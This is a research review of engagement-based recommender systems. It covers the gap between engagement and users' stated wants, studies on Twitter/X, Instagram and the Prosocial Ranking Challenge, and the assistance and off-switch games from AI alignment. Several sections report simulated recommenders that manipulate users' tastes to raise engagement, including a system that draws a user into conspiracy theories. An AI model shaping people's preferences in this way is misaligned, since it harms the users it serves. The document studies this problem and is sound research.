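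They also show that if the most engaging content differs from the most valuable content, at least one of two conditions must hold. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may give people less per item while keeping them wanting more for longer, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video. The second condition does not require a lapse of self-control, since even a perfectly disciplined viewer would watch the whole series to learn how to fix a tap.

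Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. For example, suppose $p$ never exceeds 0.05, $v$ always lies within 0.1 of 4, and the best feed has sessions of 6 items. By their bound, maximising engagement then reduces the user's net value of about 18 by at most 1.4. But the platform can't observe $p$ or $v$, so it can't confirm from session lengths that these conditions hold.

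Some experiments on behaviour can help. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a break into the feed. If many people leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there. Similarly, if autoplay increases views of one type of video far more than others, that type is probably more moreish. Both inferences depend on assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which the designer has to supply because the data do not. For example, someone may leave at a break because the break itself was annoying.

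Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that the errors will be biased towards impulsive behaviour. Impulsive responses are faster, more frequent and more consistent than considered ones, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will end up favouring them. This mechanism is a hypothesis, and predictability alone can't fully explain the bias, since rankers don't promote a video that everyone predictably scrolls past. The argument works only if the content that triggers impulsive responses also gets more responses.

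### What it costs a user to steer

A user who notices the problem can try to correct it by refusing tempting items. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculated what this takes. In the model, the user's considered self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm maximises engagement and updates its estimate of what kind of user it is serving.

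One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The singer's songs hold her attention longer, so the algorithm prefers to play them. Let a calm piece be worth $r_b = 10$ to her and one of the singer's songs $r_a = 8$. If she refuses a song, she gets nothing in that round, but the algorithm learns her type and plays calm music from then on. Let $\gamma$ be the weight she gives to each round relative to the one before. Refusing is worthwhile if

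$$\frac{\gamma\, r_b}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a} = 5.$$

She looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ rounds ahead. If that is more than five, she steers the algorithm. If not, she accepts every song, and the algorithm infers that songs are what she came for. If the song were worth 9.5, she would have to look 20 rounds ahead to steer it, even though she would lose only 0.5 per round by accepting the song.

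This threshold applies to users with minority tastes. If enough users want calm music, the algorithm plays it by default or switches to it after a little negative feedback. The burden of correcting the recommendations therefore falls on users whom the algorithm wrongly treats as part of the majority.

A button for signaling disinterest makes it easier for users to show what they want, if pressing it is only slightly inconvenient. Suppose the singer's songs hold the user's attention twice as long as calm music and pressing the button lowers her utility by 0.5. The critical horizon then falls from 5 rounds to 3.25, because she can signal her preference without giving up every song in the meantime.

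Steering is probably harder in practice. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, so a single refusal reveals that user's type. A deployed recommender would have to learn how each type behaves from noisy data, where a user may have skipped a song only because the phone rang.

### When showing an item changes the taste for it

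The standard bandit model assumes that a user's tastes stay fixed. But if showing someone cooking videos makes them like cooking videos more, the system is changing the quantity it is trying to estimate.

The closed feedback loop described earlier is a simpler problem because it distorts the data without changing users' tastes. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which the loop makes a film recommender wrongly estimate that two users have the same taste. Recommending films at random avoids this mistake. Exploration is the right remedy there because the users' tastes stay the same while the system learns them.

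In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated the harder case, in which a user's interests change as they view items. The user has an interest level $\mu$ in each of 100 items and clicks on a displayed item with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click adds $\delta$ to the interest level, and a view without a click subtracts $\delta$. Each item has its own $\delta$, between −0.01 and 0.01. For an item with $\delta = 0.01$ that starts at a 50% click rate, 300 more clicks than views without a click raise the rate to 95%.

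The paper's theorems show that under mild conditions, an interest that behaves like this eventually reaches arbitrarily extreme values if the system keeps showing the item. The choice of recommender affects only how fast this happens. Over 5,000 rounds with five items shown in each, interests moved away from their starting point fastest under a system that knew the user's current interests exactly and always showed the top five. Thompson sampling was the next fastest, followed by UCB and then random recommendations. Under every system except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the system's picks soon narrowed to the same few items.

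A Thompson sampler could end up with the same posterior whether it had found something the user already liked or had caused the user to like it. In both cases its click rate would rise and its posterior would narrow around a few favourites, so it would appear to be working well. Even a log showing the click rate rising over time wouldn't settle what the user wants, because better targeting and a passing fashion can produce the same curve.

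### When exploration slows the drift

Exploration slows this kind of loop when it spreads exposure over many items. UCB has to show every new item at least once, so with 10,000 items and 25,000 places to fill, two fifths of the places go to first showings. In the simulation, larger catalogues slowed the drift under both bandit algorithms but sped it up under the system with perfect knowledge, which could find more items whose appeal grew quickly.

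Steadily adding new items reduces drift further. When the catalogue grew with the square root of time, drift stopped under random choice and nearly stopped under UCB, but continued under Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling needed the catalogue to grow in proportion to time, which in this test meant five new items each round, as many as the user saw. It needed more new items because it returns to an item as soon as that item has done well, whereas UCB keeps switching to items it hasn't tried.

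A little exploration can also make the drift worse. When Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the scores of the system with perfect knowledge, small amounts sped up the drift and only larger amounts slowed it. With a little noise, the system occasionally showed an item the user didn't yet care much about but could quickly come to love, and then kept showing it. A small share of random picks in an otherwise greedy system could plausibly have the same effect.

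The simulation does not show whether the user is worse off. Someone who develops a passion for cooking and someone who becomes absorbed in conspiracy theories both count as cases of extreme drift. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that interest in one item does not affect interest in another, and they note that nobody can observe interests directly in practice.

### Planning ahead makes the incentive stronger

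*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares recommenders by how far they move people's tastes. Its simulated users gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy, and some tastes make their choices more predictable. One recommender maximises engagement with the next item only, another uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole sequence, and a third does the same with a penalty for moving tastes too far.

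The table scores each recommender's choices against the user's tastes at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole sequence with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

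The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the items it showed had slightly negative value by the user's original standards. A company that tracked only engagement would have launched that version. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that shifting users' tastes would increase engagement. The penalised version also scores highly partly because it was trained on all three columns. They describe its loss of engagement as slight, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is 30%, which few companies would accept. To infer tastes from choices, they also had to assume a formula linking the two, the same kind of assumption needed in the example of items A and B.

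Most of the bandits in the earlier sections resemble the first row, since they maximise an immediate reward and don't plan. Delaying the reward moves a system some way towards the second row. Spotify's 60-day reward gives a high score to podcasts that start a habit, whether the listener already wanted such a show or came to want it by listening. Starting a habit may be just what a good podcast recommendation does, but the reward would be the same for a habit the listener would rather not have.

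### Which tastes should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why even full knowledge of someone's preferences may not settle what to recommend. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would come to believe them and want more. The first such recommendation scores −100 by his current tastes, and each later one scores +100 by his new tastes. Three recommendations total +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will show him conspiracy theories and change what he believes. Engagement rewards work the same way because each click reflects the user's preferences at that time.

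Scoring everything by Bob's initial tastes would prevent the conversion. But if Bob had arrived as a believer, the same rule would make the system feed his beliefs indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count, such as a person's initial or current ones. They find that each rule either encourages influence that people may object to or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing.

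They also point out that the same numbers could describe a welcome change. If the −100 came from a beginner's first piano lesson and the +100s from playing well, few people would object to the influence. Both stories produce the same data, so even a complete record of what Bob wanted at every moment wouldn't settle whether the system should serve his earlier or later preferences without a judgement about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

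### The case for trusting behaviour

There are good reasons why companies still rely on engagement, and each depends on an assumption that someone can examine.

Behaviour is the only evidence available for most items. A new video with 1,000 views may have 60 clicks and no survey answers. More data reduces noise but not bias, so relying on engagement makes sense only if it ranks items in roughly the right order. Clicks can do this even when gladness varies between items. In the opening example, clicks pick the right item unless B's clickers are glad at least 1.67 times as often as A's. If click rates across a catalogue differ by a factor of ten and gladness by a factor of two, clicks will get most comparisons right. Errors are most likely near the top of the ranking, where the remaining candidates all have high click rates and differences in gladness are more likely to decide which is best.

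Behaviour is trustworthy evidence of what users want only if they are choosing for themselves and in the moment. Many are not, even though watching a video to send a signal takes more time than ticking a box. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see. The sample is small and came from an online panel, but it is enough to show that the practice isn't rare. The paper also proves that when a group boosts niche content that the algorithm has overlooked, it can improve recommendations for the minority who like it. The boost increases total engagement too, so a platform that maximises engagement has no reason to discourage it, even though some of its data no longer reflect the boosters' own tastes.

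Stated wishes can be aspirational. People may ask for documentaries and then watch comedies after a long day, and a service that offered only documentaries would annoy them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. The later request shows what she wants, as a defender of engagement would say, if she has changed her mind or never meant the earlier rule, but not if it is the lapse she was guarding against. Kleinberg and colleagues instead assume that the long-run self's preferences are the real ones. Their formulas depend on this assumption, and someone who thinks the evening's comedy was a good use of the time has grounds to reject it.

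The last argument is that dissatisfied users leave, so a platform can't make people worse off for long without noticing. Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports part of this. In the earlier example, with $v = 4$ and $q = 0.5$, suppose 900 people have alternatives worth anywhere from 0 to 3 per item, spread evenly. When $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average session doubles from 3 items to 6, but the number of people who use the platform falls from 800 to 400. Total viewing stays at 2,400 items. A team that tracks only session length would take this as a success, and would need to count users as well to see the problem.

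This check works only if people can foresee how a visit will go and have a good alternative. Someone whose friends all use the same service may stay even when the feed makes them worse off, and if every rival feed is just as hard to stop watching, users gain little by switching. The check also detects only losses large enough to drive people away. In the same example, the net value of each visit falls from 5 to 2 for a user whose alternative is worth 1 per item, but the company sees that user stay and watch twice as much.

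## Measuring the gap between engagement and stated wants

The most direct way to measure the gap is to ask people about the posts an algorithm picked for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. At the same time, the researchers queried Twitter's data service for the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

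Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. People could take part up to four times, and the final data contain 1,730 completed surveys.

### A narrow win overall and a loss on politics

For each person $u$, Milli and colleagues averaged the answers for the engagement timeline, $\bar Y_u^{E}$, and for the chronological one, $\bar Y_u^{C}$. The effect of the algorithm is the average difference across the $n$ people:

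$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\left(\bar Y_u^{E}-\bar Y_u^{C}\right).$$

They divided this by the standard deviation (SD) of people's chronological averages. The raw scores in the table come from an earlier manuscript with the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

| | Chronological timeline | Engagement timeline | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 SD (p = 0.022) |
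| Political tweets | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 SD (p = 0.005) |

Both differences are small. To close the gap on politics, users would have to change their answer from "indifferent" to "yes" for five to seven of every hundred political tweets in the engagement timeline. Even in that timeline, political tweets scored on average about halfway between the two answers.

The averages also imply that non-political tweets scored higher in the engagement timeline than in the chronological one. Political tweets scored below the overall average in the engagement timeline, so the other tweets there must have scored above 0.526. In the chronological timeline, political tweets scored above the overall average, so the other tweets must have scored below 0.507. This assumes that the people in the second row, which includes only those who saw political tweets in both timelines, rated tweets much like everyone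 else.

Anger probably explains part of the political result. Political tweets in the engagement timeline sounded angrier by 0.75 SD, and readers felt angrier by 0.37 SD. Across all tweets, the engagement timeline made people feel worse about their political opponents by 0.17 SD. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because companies keep the algorithms that bring people back. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

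Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement timeline. By that measure, the algorithm did better on both political and non-political tweets, but by users' own answers it did better only on non-political ones.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole, and each survey captured one moment. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, since people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. That would make the two timelines more alike and the measured gap smaller.

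### What changes when stated preferences set the order

The two timelines shared 2.35 tweets on average, so each person had rated about 18 different ones. Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets that scored highest in each person's answers, breaking ties at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility towards political opponents than the engagement timeline, and readers had felt happier about its tweets.

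Ranking by readers' answers improved the tone, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The timeline also removed attacks on the reader's own side and kept about as many attacks on the other side. If a liberal user's 18 tweets include two attacks on liberals and two on conservatives, and she wants to see only the attacks on conservatives, ranking by her answers halves the number of attacks but leaves only those on conservatives. Accordingly, readers felt no better about their opponents after reading the tweets in this timeline than after reading those in the engagement timeline.

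This result may be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues contrast it with research by Agan, Davenport and colleagues on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. The small pool of tweets also matters, because a user who would welcome a civil argument from the other side could not choose one if none of the 18 tweets contained it.

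With only three possible answers, ties are common. If someone says "yes" to 13 tweets, three of them are dropped at random to leave ten. Milli and colleagues used these ties to pursue a second goal while still following users' stated wants. When they broke ties in favour of tweets less hostile towards opponents, the timeline had much less hostile content and didn't show people more of their own side.

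This third timeline was built to satisfy stated preferences, and no one scrolled through it. It shows how the content would change, but not whether people would like the feed after a month.

### Followed accounts and amplified posts

More recently, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared posts on X with users' general values instead of asking users about each post. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. The participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and respect for rules, and a language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed.

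A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. People's rankings of their own values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.150 with the values the algorithm amplified. The algorithm favoured posts about tradition and conformity and demoted posts about caring and dependability, so a user who put caring first would see less of it than they would expect from the accounts they followed.

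The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). In a replication, the figure was similar for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in users' behavior over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched the user's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies did not, and for Democrats the correlation was −0.07. People often reply to posts they object to. The weights that Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and in the 2026 code described earlier the ratio was still ten to one. A user who objects to a post in a reply may therefore get more posts like it.

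If this account is right, the problem is the weight given to replies, and exploration would only help the system find more posts that the user will argue with. But the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement data, and the personal data contain 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test. People can also hold a value without wanting to read posts about it, as when a nurse who cares deeply about caring for others prefers to read about football after work.

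### Ten coins and one minute

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal news feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they did not engage significantly more with the high-quality sources.

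The study can't show how common this gap is. Its final sample was 20 people, and Kim and colleagues excluded anyone without a gap because they wanted to interview people about it. They counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached this stage, 34 met the definition. But ten coins across eight posts average 1.25 each, so someone with no preference would give most posts a single coin and could easily count as having a gap.

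In the interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did, and participants found them more satisfying. But they were judging their own work, and the engagement ranking wasn't personalised to anyone. People may also choose more responsibly for someone else than for themselves.

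These feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, which seems to conflict with the side effect on Twitter. The results may differ because Kim and colleagues deliberately balanced the 15 posts, whereas most of the tweets that the Twitter users chose among came from accounts they already followed or had been picked by an engagement ranker.

### Changing the feed for weeks or months

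Surveys about single posts can't show how people feel after using a different feed for a while. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

Among the 1,206 people who had been using X's chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.25). Among the rest, switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD (not statistically significant). Neither change had a statistically significant effect on life satisfaction. However, the intervals for engagement extend 0.06 to 0.11 SD either side of the estimate, and if the margins for life satisfaction were similar, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.05 SD.

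Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative political activists and kept following them after switching it off. This supports the concern, raised about the Twitter survey, that a chronological feed partly reflects what an algorithm showed people earlier.

The largest test of alternative rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which began as a competition for algorithms that might reduce political hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension either passed each participant's feed to one of five ranking algorithms or left it unchanged. Two algorithms moved up posts that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and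 outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that challenge political stereotypes, or posts likely to interest both parties.

| Outcome, all five rankers combined | Change |
|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of experiences on social media | −0.038 SD |
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 SD |
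| Well-being | No significant effect |

The experience index combines four questions about the previous two weeks. A drop of 0.038 SD would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to between the 48th and 49th. Most of the drop came from two rankers, one that added news (−0.068 SD) and one that challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD), and both also appeared to increase time on X. People can evidently use a service slightly more while reporting a slightly worse experience, which is the pattern critics attribute to engagement ranking.

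The designers chose these rankers to improve politics rather than to give users what they asked for. Stray and colleagues suggest that reading negative news is unpleasant and that the added posts may have displaced ones from accounts people valued. The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening the index, so such rankers don't inevitably make things worse for users.

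The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most social media use happens on phones, and the number of survey responses fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 at the end. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the people who dropped out differed from the others. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, reports that the team has yet to analyse the text of the 196 million items participants saw, so more results should follow.

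A platform may lose little engagement by removing posts that people dislike. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a similar extension with 1,256 X users for ten days. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile political posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. Many of the hostile posts were the kind that participants in the Twitter survey had said they didn't want. Ten days is too short to tell whether people would eventually visit less.

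All these experiments change the feed for a small number of people, while everyone else keeps writing posts to suit the old ranking. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from the ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes which posts are available to see. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage, people might post less of it, and users would be choosing from a different set of posts.

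### What companies report of their own tests

Platforms can run such tests on millions of people and ask them directly, but they publish little of what they learn. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) tried to make some of this knowledge public in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They held a one-day workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, discussed 20 draft propositions and looked for agreement.

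Milli and colleagues report that the group agreed on three points. Many platforms train models to predict answers to surveys about individual posts, and use the predictions in ranking. The answers usually correlate with measures of content quality and safety, and using them can also improve retention.

These are recollections of company experiments, and no published data supports them. A company is also more likely to keep a survey question in its ranking if it improves retention, so the successes staff remember may be cases where users' wants and the company's interests already agreed. A question that made people happier but led them to visit less often might have been dropped before staff could cite it as an example.

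A journal version followed in 2025. Surveys have since become common in the largest systems. The Google and Meta work described earlier used predicted survey answers to judge experiments and looked for questions that predict return visits. But in 2025 Milli and colleagues still wrote that platforms made minimal use of stated preferences, because engagement data are far more plentiful. The code X published in 2026 mostly adds up predicted user actions.

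In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, gave the strongest company statement in favour of engagement ranking, while the Australian government was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told journalists engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores also drop sharply. He attributed this to brands and publishers overwhelming such a feed. *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026) covers the same remarks.

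Mosseri was arguing against a law that would affect his company, and he gave no satisfaction figure, survey question or sample size. "As much as 50%" may describe an extreme case. Constantin objects that lower engagement is what the Australian legislators want. That is a fair reply to his claim about engagement, but it doesn't answer his claim about satisfaction, because if satisfaction really collapses, users are losing something they value.

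Her other objection is stronger. Professional accounts post so often partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If a test switches ranking off for a few users, their chronological feeds will still be full of posts made for the ranked feed.

Mosseri's claim is also compatible with a gap between engagement and stated wants. A chronological feed doesn't select posts for quality, so it is easy to beat. Suppose users would give a chronological feed a satisfaction score of 40, an engagement-ranked feed 60 and a feed ranked by their stated wants 70. Instagram's test would show a large benefit from engagement ranking, even though ranking by stated wants would score ten points higher. Engagement ranking had a much smaller advantage over the chronological feed in the Twitter survey, but Twitter is a different service, and answers about single tweets may not match satisfaction with a whole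 feed.

### Why the measures disagree

A survey about individual posts gives every post the same weight, and people's evenings don't work that way. Suppose someone sees 20 posts in an hour. She wants to see posts like 12 of them, is indifferent to six and doesn't want the other two. The average is 0.5, close to the averages on Twitter. But one of the unwanted posts drew her into a 40-minute argument. If the other unwanted post took two minutes and the remaining 18 took one minute each, weighting her answers by time gives

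$$\frac{12\times1 - (40+2)}{60} = -0.5.$$

Both numbers are for the same evening. The first is more useful for deciding which posts to show, and the second is closer to how she might feel about the hour.

Questions about a whole feed can catch problems that post ratings miss, such as monotony. Ten posts about the same football match might each get a "yes" and still make a dull feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview version 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference 23% of the time. Such a comparison doesn't identify which posts led to the preference, so a ranking system can learn less from each answer.

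General well-being is the hardest measure to move. Work, health and family affect it far more than the order of posts does, and any one feed supplies only part of the media people see. The lack of an effect in the X and Prosocial Ranking Challenge experiments is therefore weak evidence that the ranking served people well. Stray and colleagues note that answers to questions about the past two weeks change more readily, but these answers depend on memory. To rely less on memory, the challenge also used short surveys (described in its *Dependent Variables*) that looked like posts in the feed.

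Users' regret is closer to what they would endorse on reflection, because they judge a choice after they know its consequences. The user in the example might regret the argument even though she wanted to join it at the time. But users can't regret missing something they would have loved if the feed never showed it to them, so regret is a poor measure of the value of exploration.

Willingness to pay forces people to weigh one thing against another, which a yes-or-no question doesn't. But it also depends on income and on which platforms a person's friends use. Someone might pay a good deal to keep Instagram and still want a different feed on it. None of the experiments above reports regret or willingness to pay as a main result. The coins in the young-adult study come closest, since giving one more to a fact-checker means taking one from something else. But the coins bought nothing, so participants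 could give aspirational answers without giving up anything real.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. In two studies of X, the engagement algorithm did slightly better at showing tweets people said they wanted, but worse at showing posts that matched their values. The studies took place more than a year apart, so changes at X may explain some of the difference. But even within the first study, the algorithm's tweets made readers both angrier and happier, so asking only about anger would have led to a different conclusion than asking only about happiness.

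### The size of the gap and the part exploration plays

The gap between engagement and stated wants looks small when averaged over everything in a feed, and engagement ranking is probably better than no ranking. The best evidence of harm concerns political posts, where people wanted the algorithm's picks less than the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Low-quality news may be another case, but the evidence comes from a study that selected people for having the gap, so it can't be used to estimate the gap's size. The gap can also be large for a minority when the average is small, as the difference between Democrats and Republicans on X suggests.

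Nearly all of this evidence comes from American users of text-heavy social networks, and much of it from the months around the 2024 election. It covers little of what the bandit systems in earlier sections recommend, such as podcasts, products and short videos. With those items, the urge to keep going may matter more than anger, and a survey with separate questions about each of ten posts would be a poor way to detect it.

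None of these studies separates the effect of exploration from the effect of the objective. The comparisons with a chronological feed don't fully isolate the objective either, because an algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The effect of exploration would be very hard to detect in such a study. Suppose one post in 35 is exploratory, which is X's limit for little-seen posts, and people rate that post 0.2 lower than the one it replaced. The feed's average rating would fall by less than 0.006. The overall effect in the Twitter survey had a standard error of about 0.01, so a survey of the same design would need about 20,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

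The closest evidence comes from the company tests described earlier that changed exploration but kept the objective fixed. LinkedIn's random draws cut unsubscribes from its marketing emails by 1.5%, and unsubscribing is a fairly clear statement of what someone doesn't want. On Google's short-video platform, a model trained on exploratory data increased satisfaction, but the test measured satisfaction using survey answers predicted by a second model.

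A platform could separate the two effects with four groups of users. Two groups would get a ranker trained on engagement, and two would get a ranker trained on survey answers. One group in each pair would also get exploration. Each ranker would have to learn only from its own group. The platform would also have to ask random samples of all four groups the same questions, including some about posts their ranker had not chosen. The results would show whether exploration brings people more of what they want under either objective, or mainly helps an engagement ranker find what holds their attention. No platform appears to have published such a test.

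## Representing uncertainty about the reward and asking users

Every ranker in those experiments had a fixed objective. An engineer could instead treat the objective as unknown and let the system learn it. The system would then need a prior over what users might want, evidence about their preferences beyond what clicks provide, and a rule for when to ask the user or hold back.

### Why a prior isn't enough

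The order of the two videos from earlier depended on the value of a share. The first gets likes from 4% of viewers and shares from 1%, and the second gets 2% of each. Suppose a like is worth 1, and the team thinks a share is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. Averaged over the two cases, the first video scores 0.07 and the second 0.08. The team would have got the same scores by setting the value of a share at 3, so the prior makes no difference.

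More generally, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were the true one. A prior becomes useful once the team can find out more. If the team could learn the value of a share first, it would show the first video when a share is worth 1 (scoring 0.05) and the second when a share is worth 5 (scoring 0.12). The average is 0.085, compared with 0.08 without learning the value, so the gain is 0.005 per view, equivalent to 5,000 likes per million views.

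Without such evidence, Thompson sampling can make recommendations worse. In the earlier example, 10% of viewers clicked item A and 6% clicked item B. With uniform priors on the share of clickers who were glad, B had a 30% chance of being worth more, and further clicks couldn't change that. A Thompson sampler drawing from this posterior would show B in 30% of views indefinitely. Under those priors, A pleases an average of 5 people per 100 views and B pleases 3, so the sampler would please 0.6 fewer people per 100 views than always showing A, and it would learn nothing about which item is worth more.

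### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard formal treatment, a model that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the person wants. The person knows both $\theta$ and the robot's prior over it, while the robot starts with only the prior and learns about $\theta$ by watching what the person does. In a recommender, $\theta$ could include the value of a share, so the system would have a posterior over the weights as well as over the click rates.

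The paper proves that the person and the robot can play optimally even if the robot remembers only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. It also shows that the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, $\theta$ is the value of a paperclip and $1-\theta$ the value of a staple. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot's prior is uniform. Without the robot, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If everyone with $\theta$ above 0.5 did that, the robot would estimate $\theta$ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.04 but show the robot that the two are almost equally good. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

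Methods that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose as they would if no system were learning from them. Someone who skips a favourite song to steer the algorithm breaks that assumption, and a system that treats the skip as a sign of her taste will infer that she dislikes the singer.

Assistance games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while its own environment has about $10^{400}$. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over time, they earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Better algorithms still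 don't supply the prior distribution over rewards, which *AssistanceZero* defines for its own environment but which nobody has for the wants of a billion users.

### When to ask and when to hold back

The off-switch game is a small assistance game about a single decision. A robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, with zero for switching off, and let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

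$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose a video app can autoplay another episode late at night. There is a 70% chance that the episode is worth 2 to the viewer and a 30% chance that it is worth −3 because she loses sleep. Playing it is worth 0.5 on average, so an app that can't ask should play it. If the app asks and she always answers correctly, she gains 2 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 1.4. Asking therefore adds 0.9, so the app should ask unless the interruption bothers her more than that.

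Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm. For a normally distributed belief with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and for people who sometimes err, they derive

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

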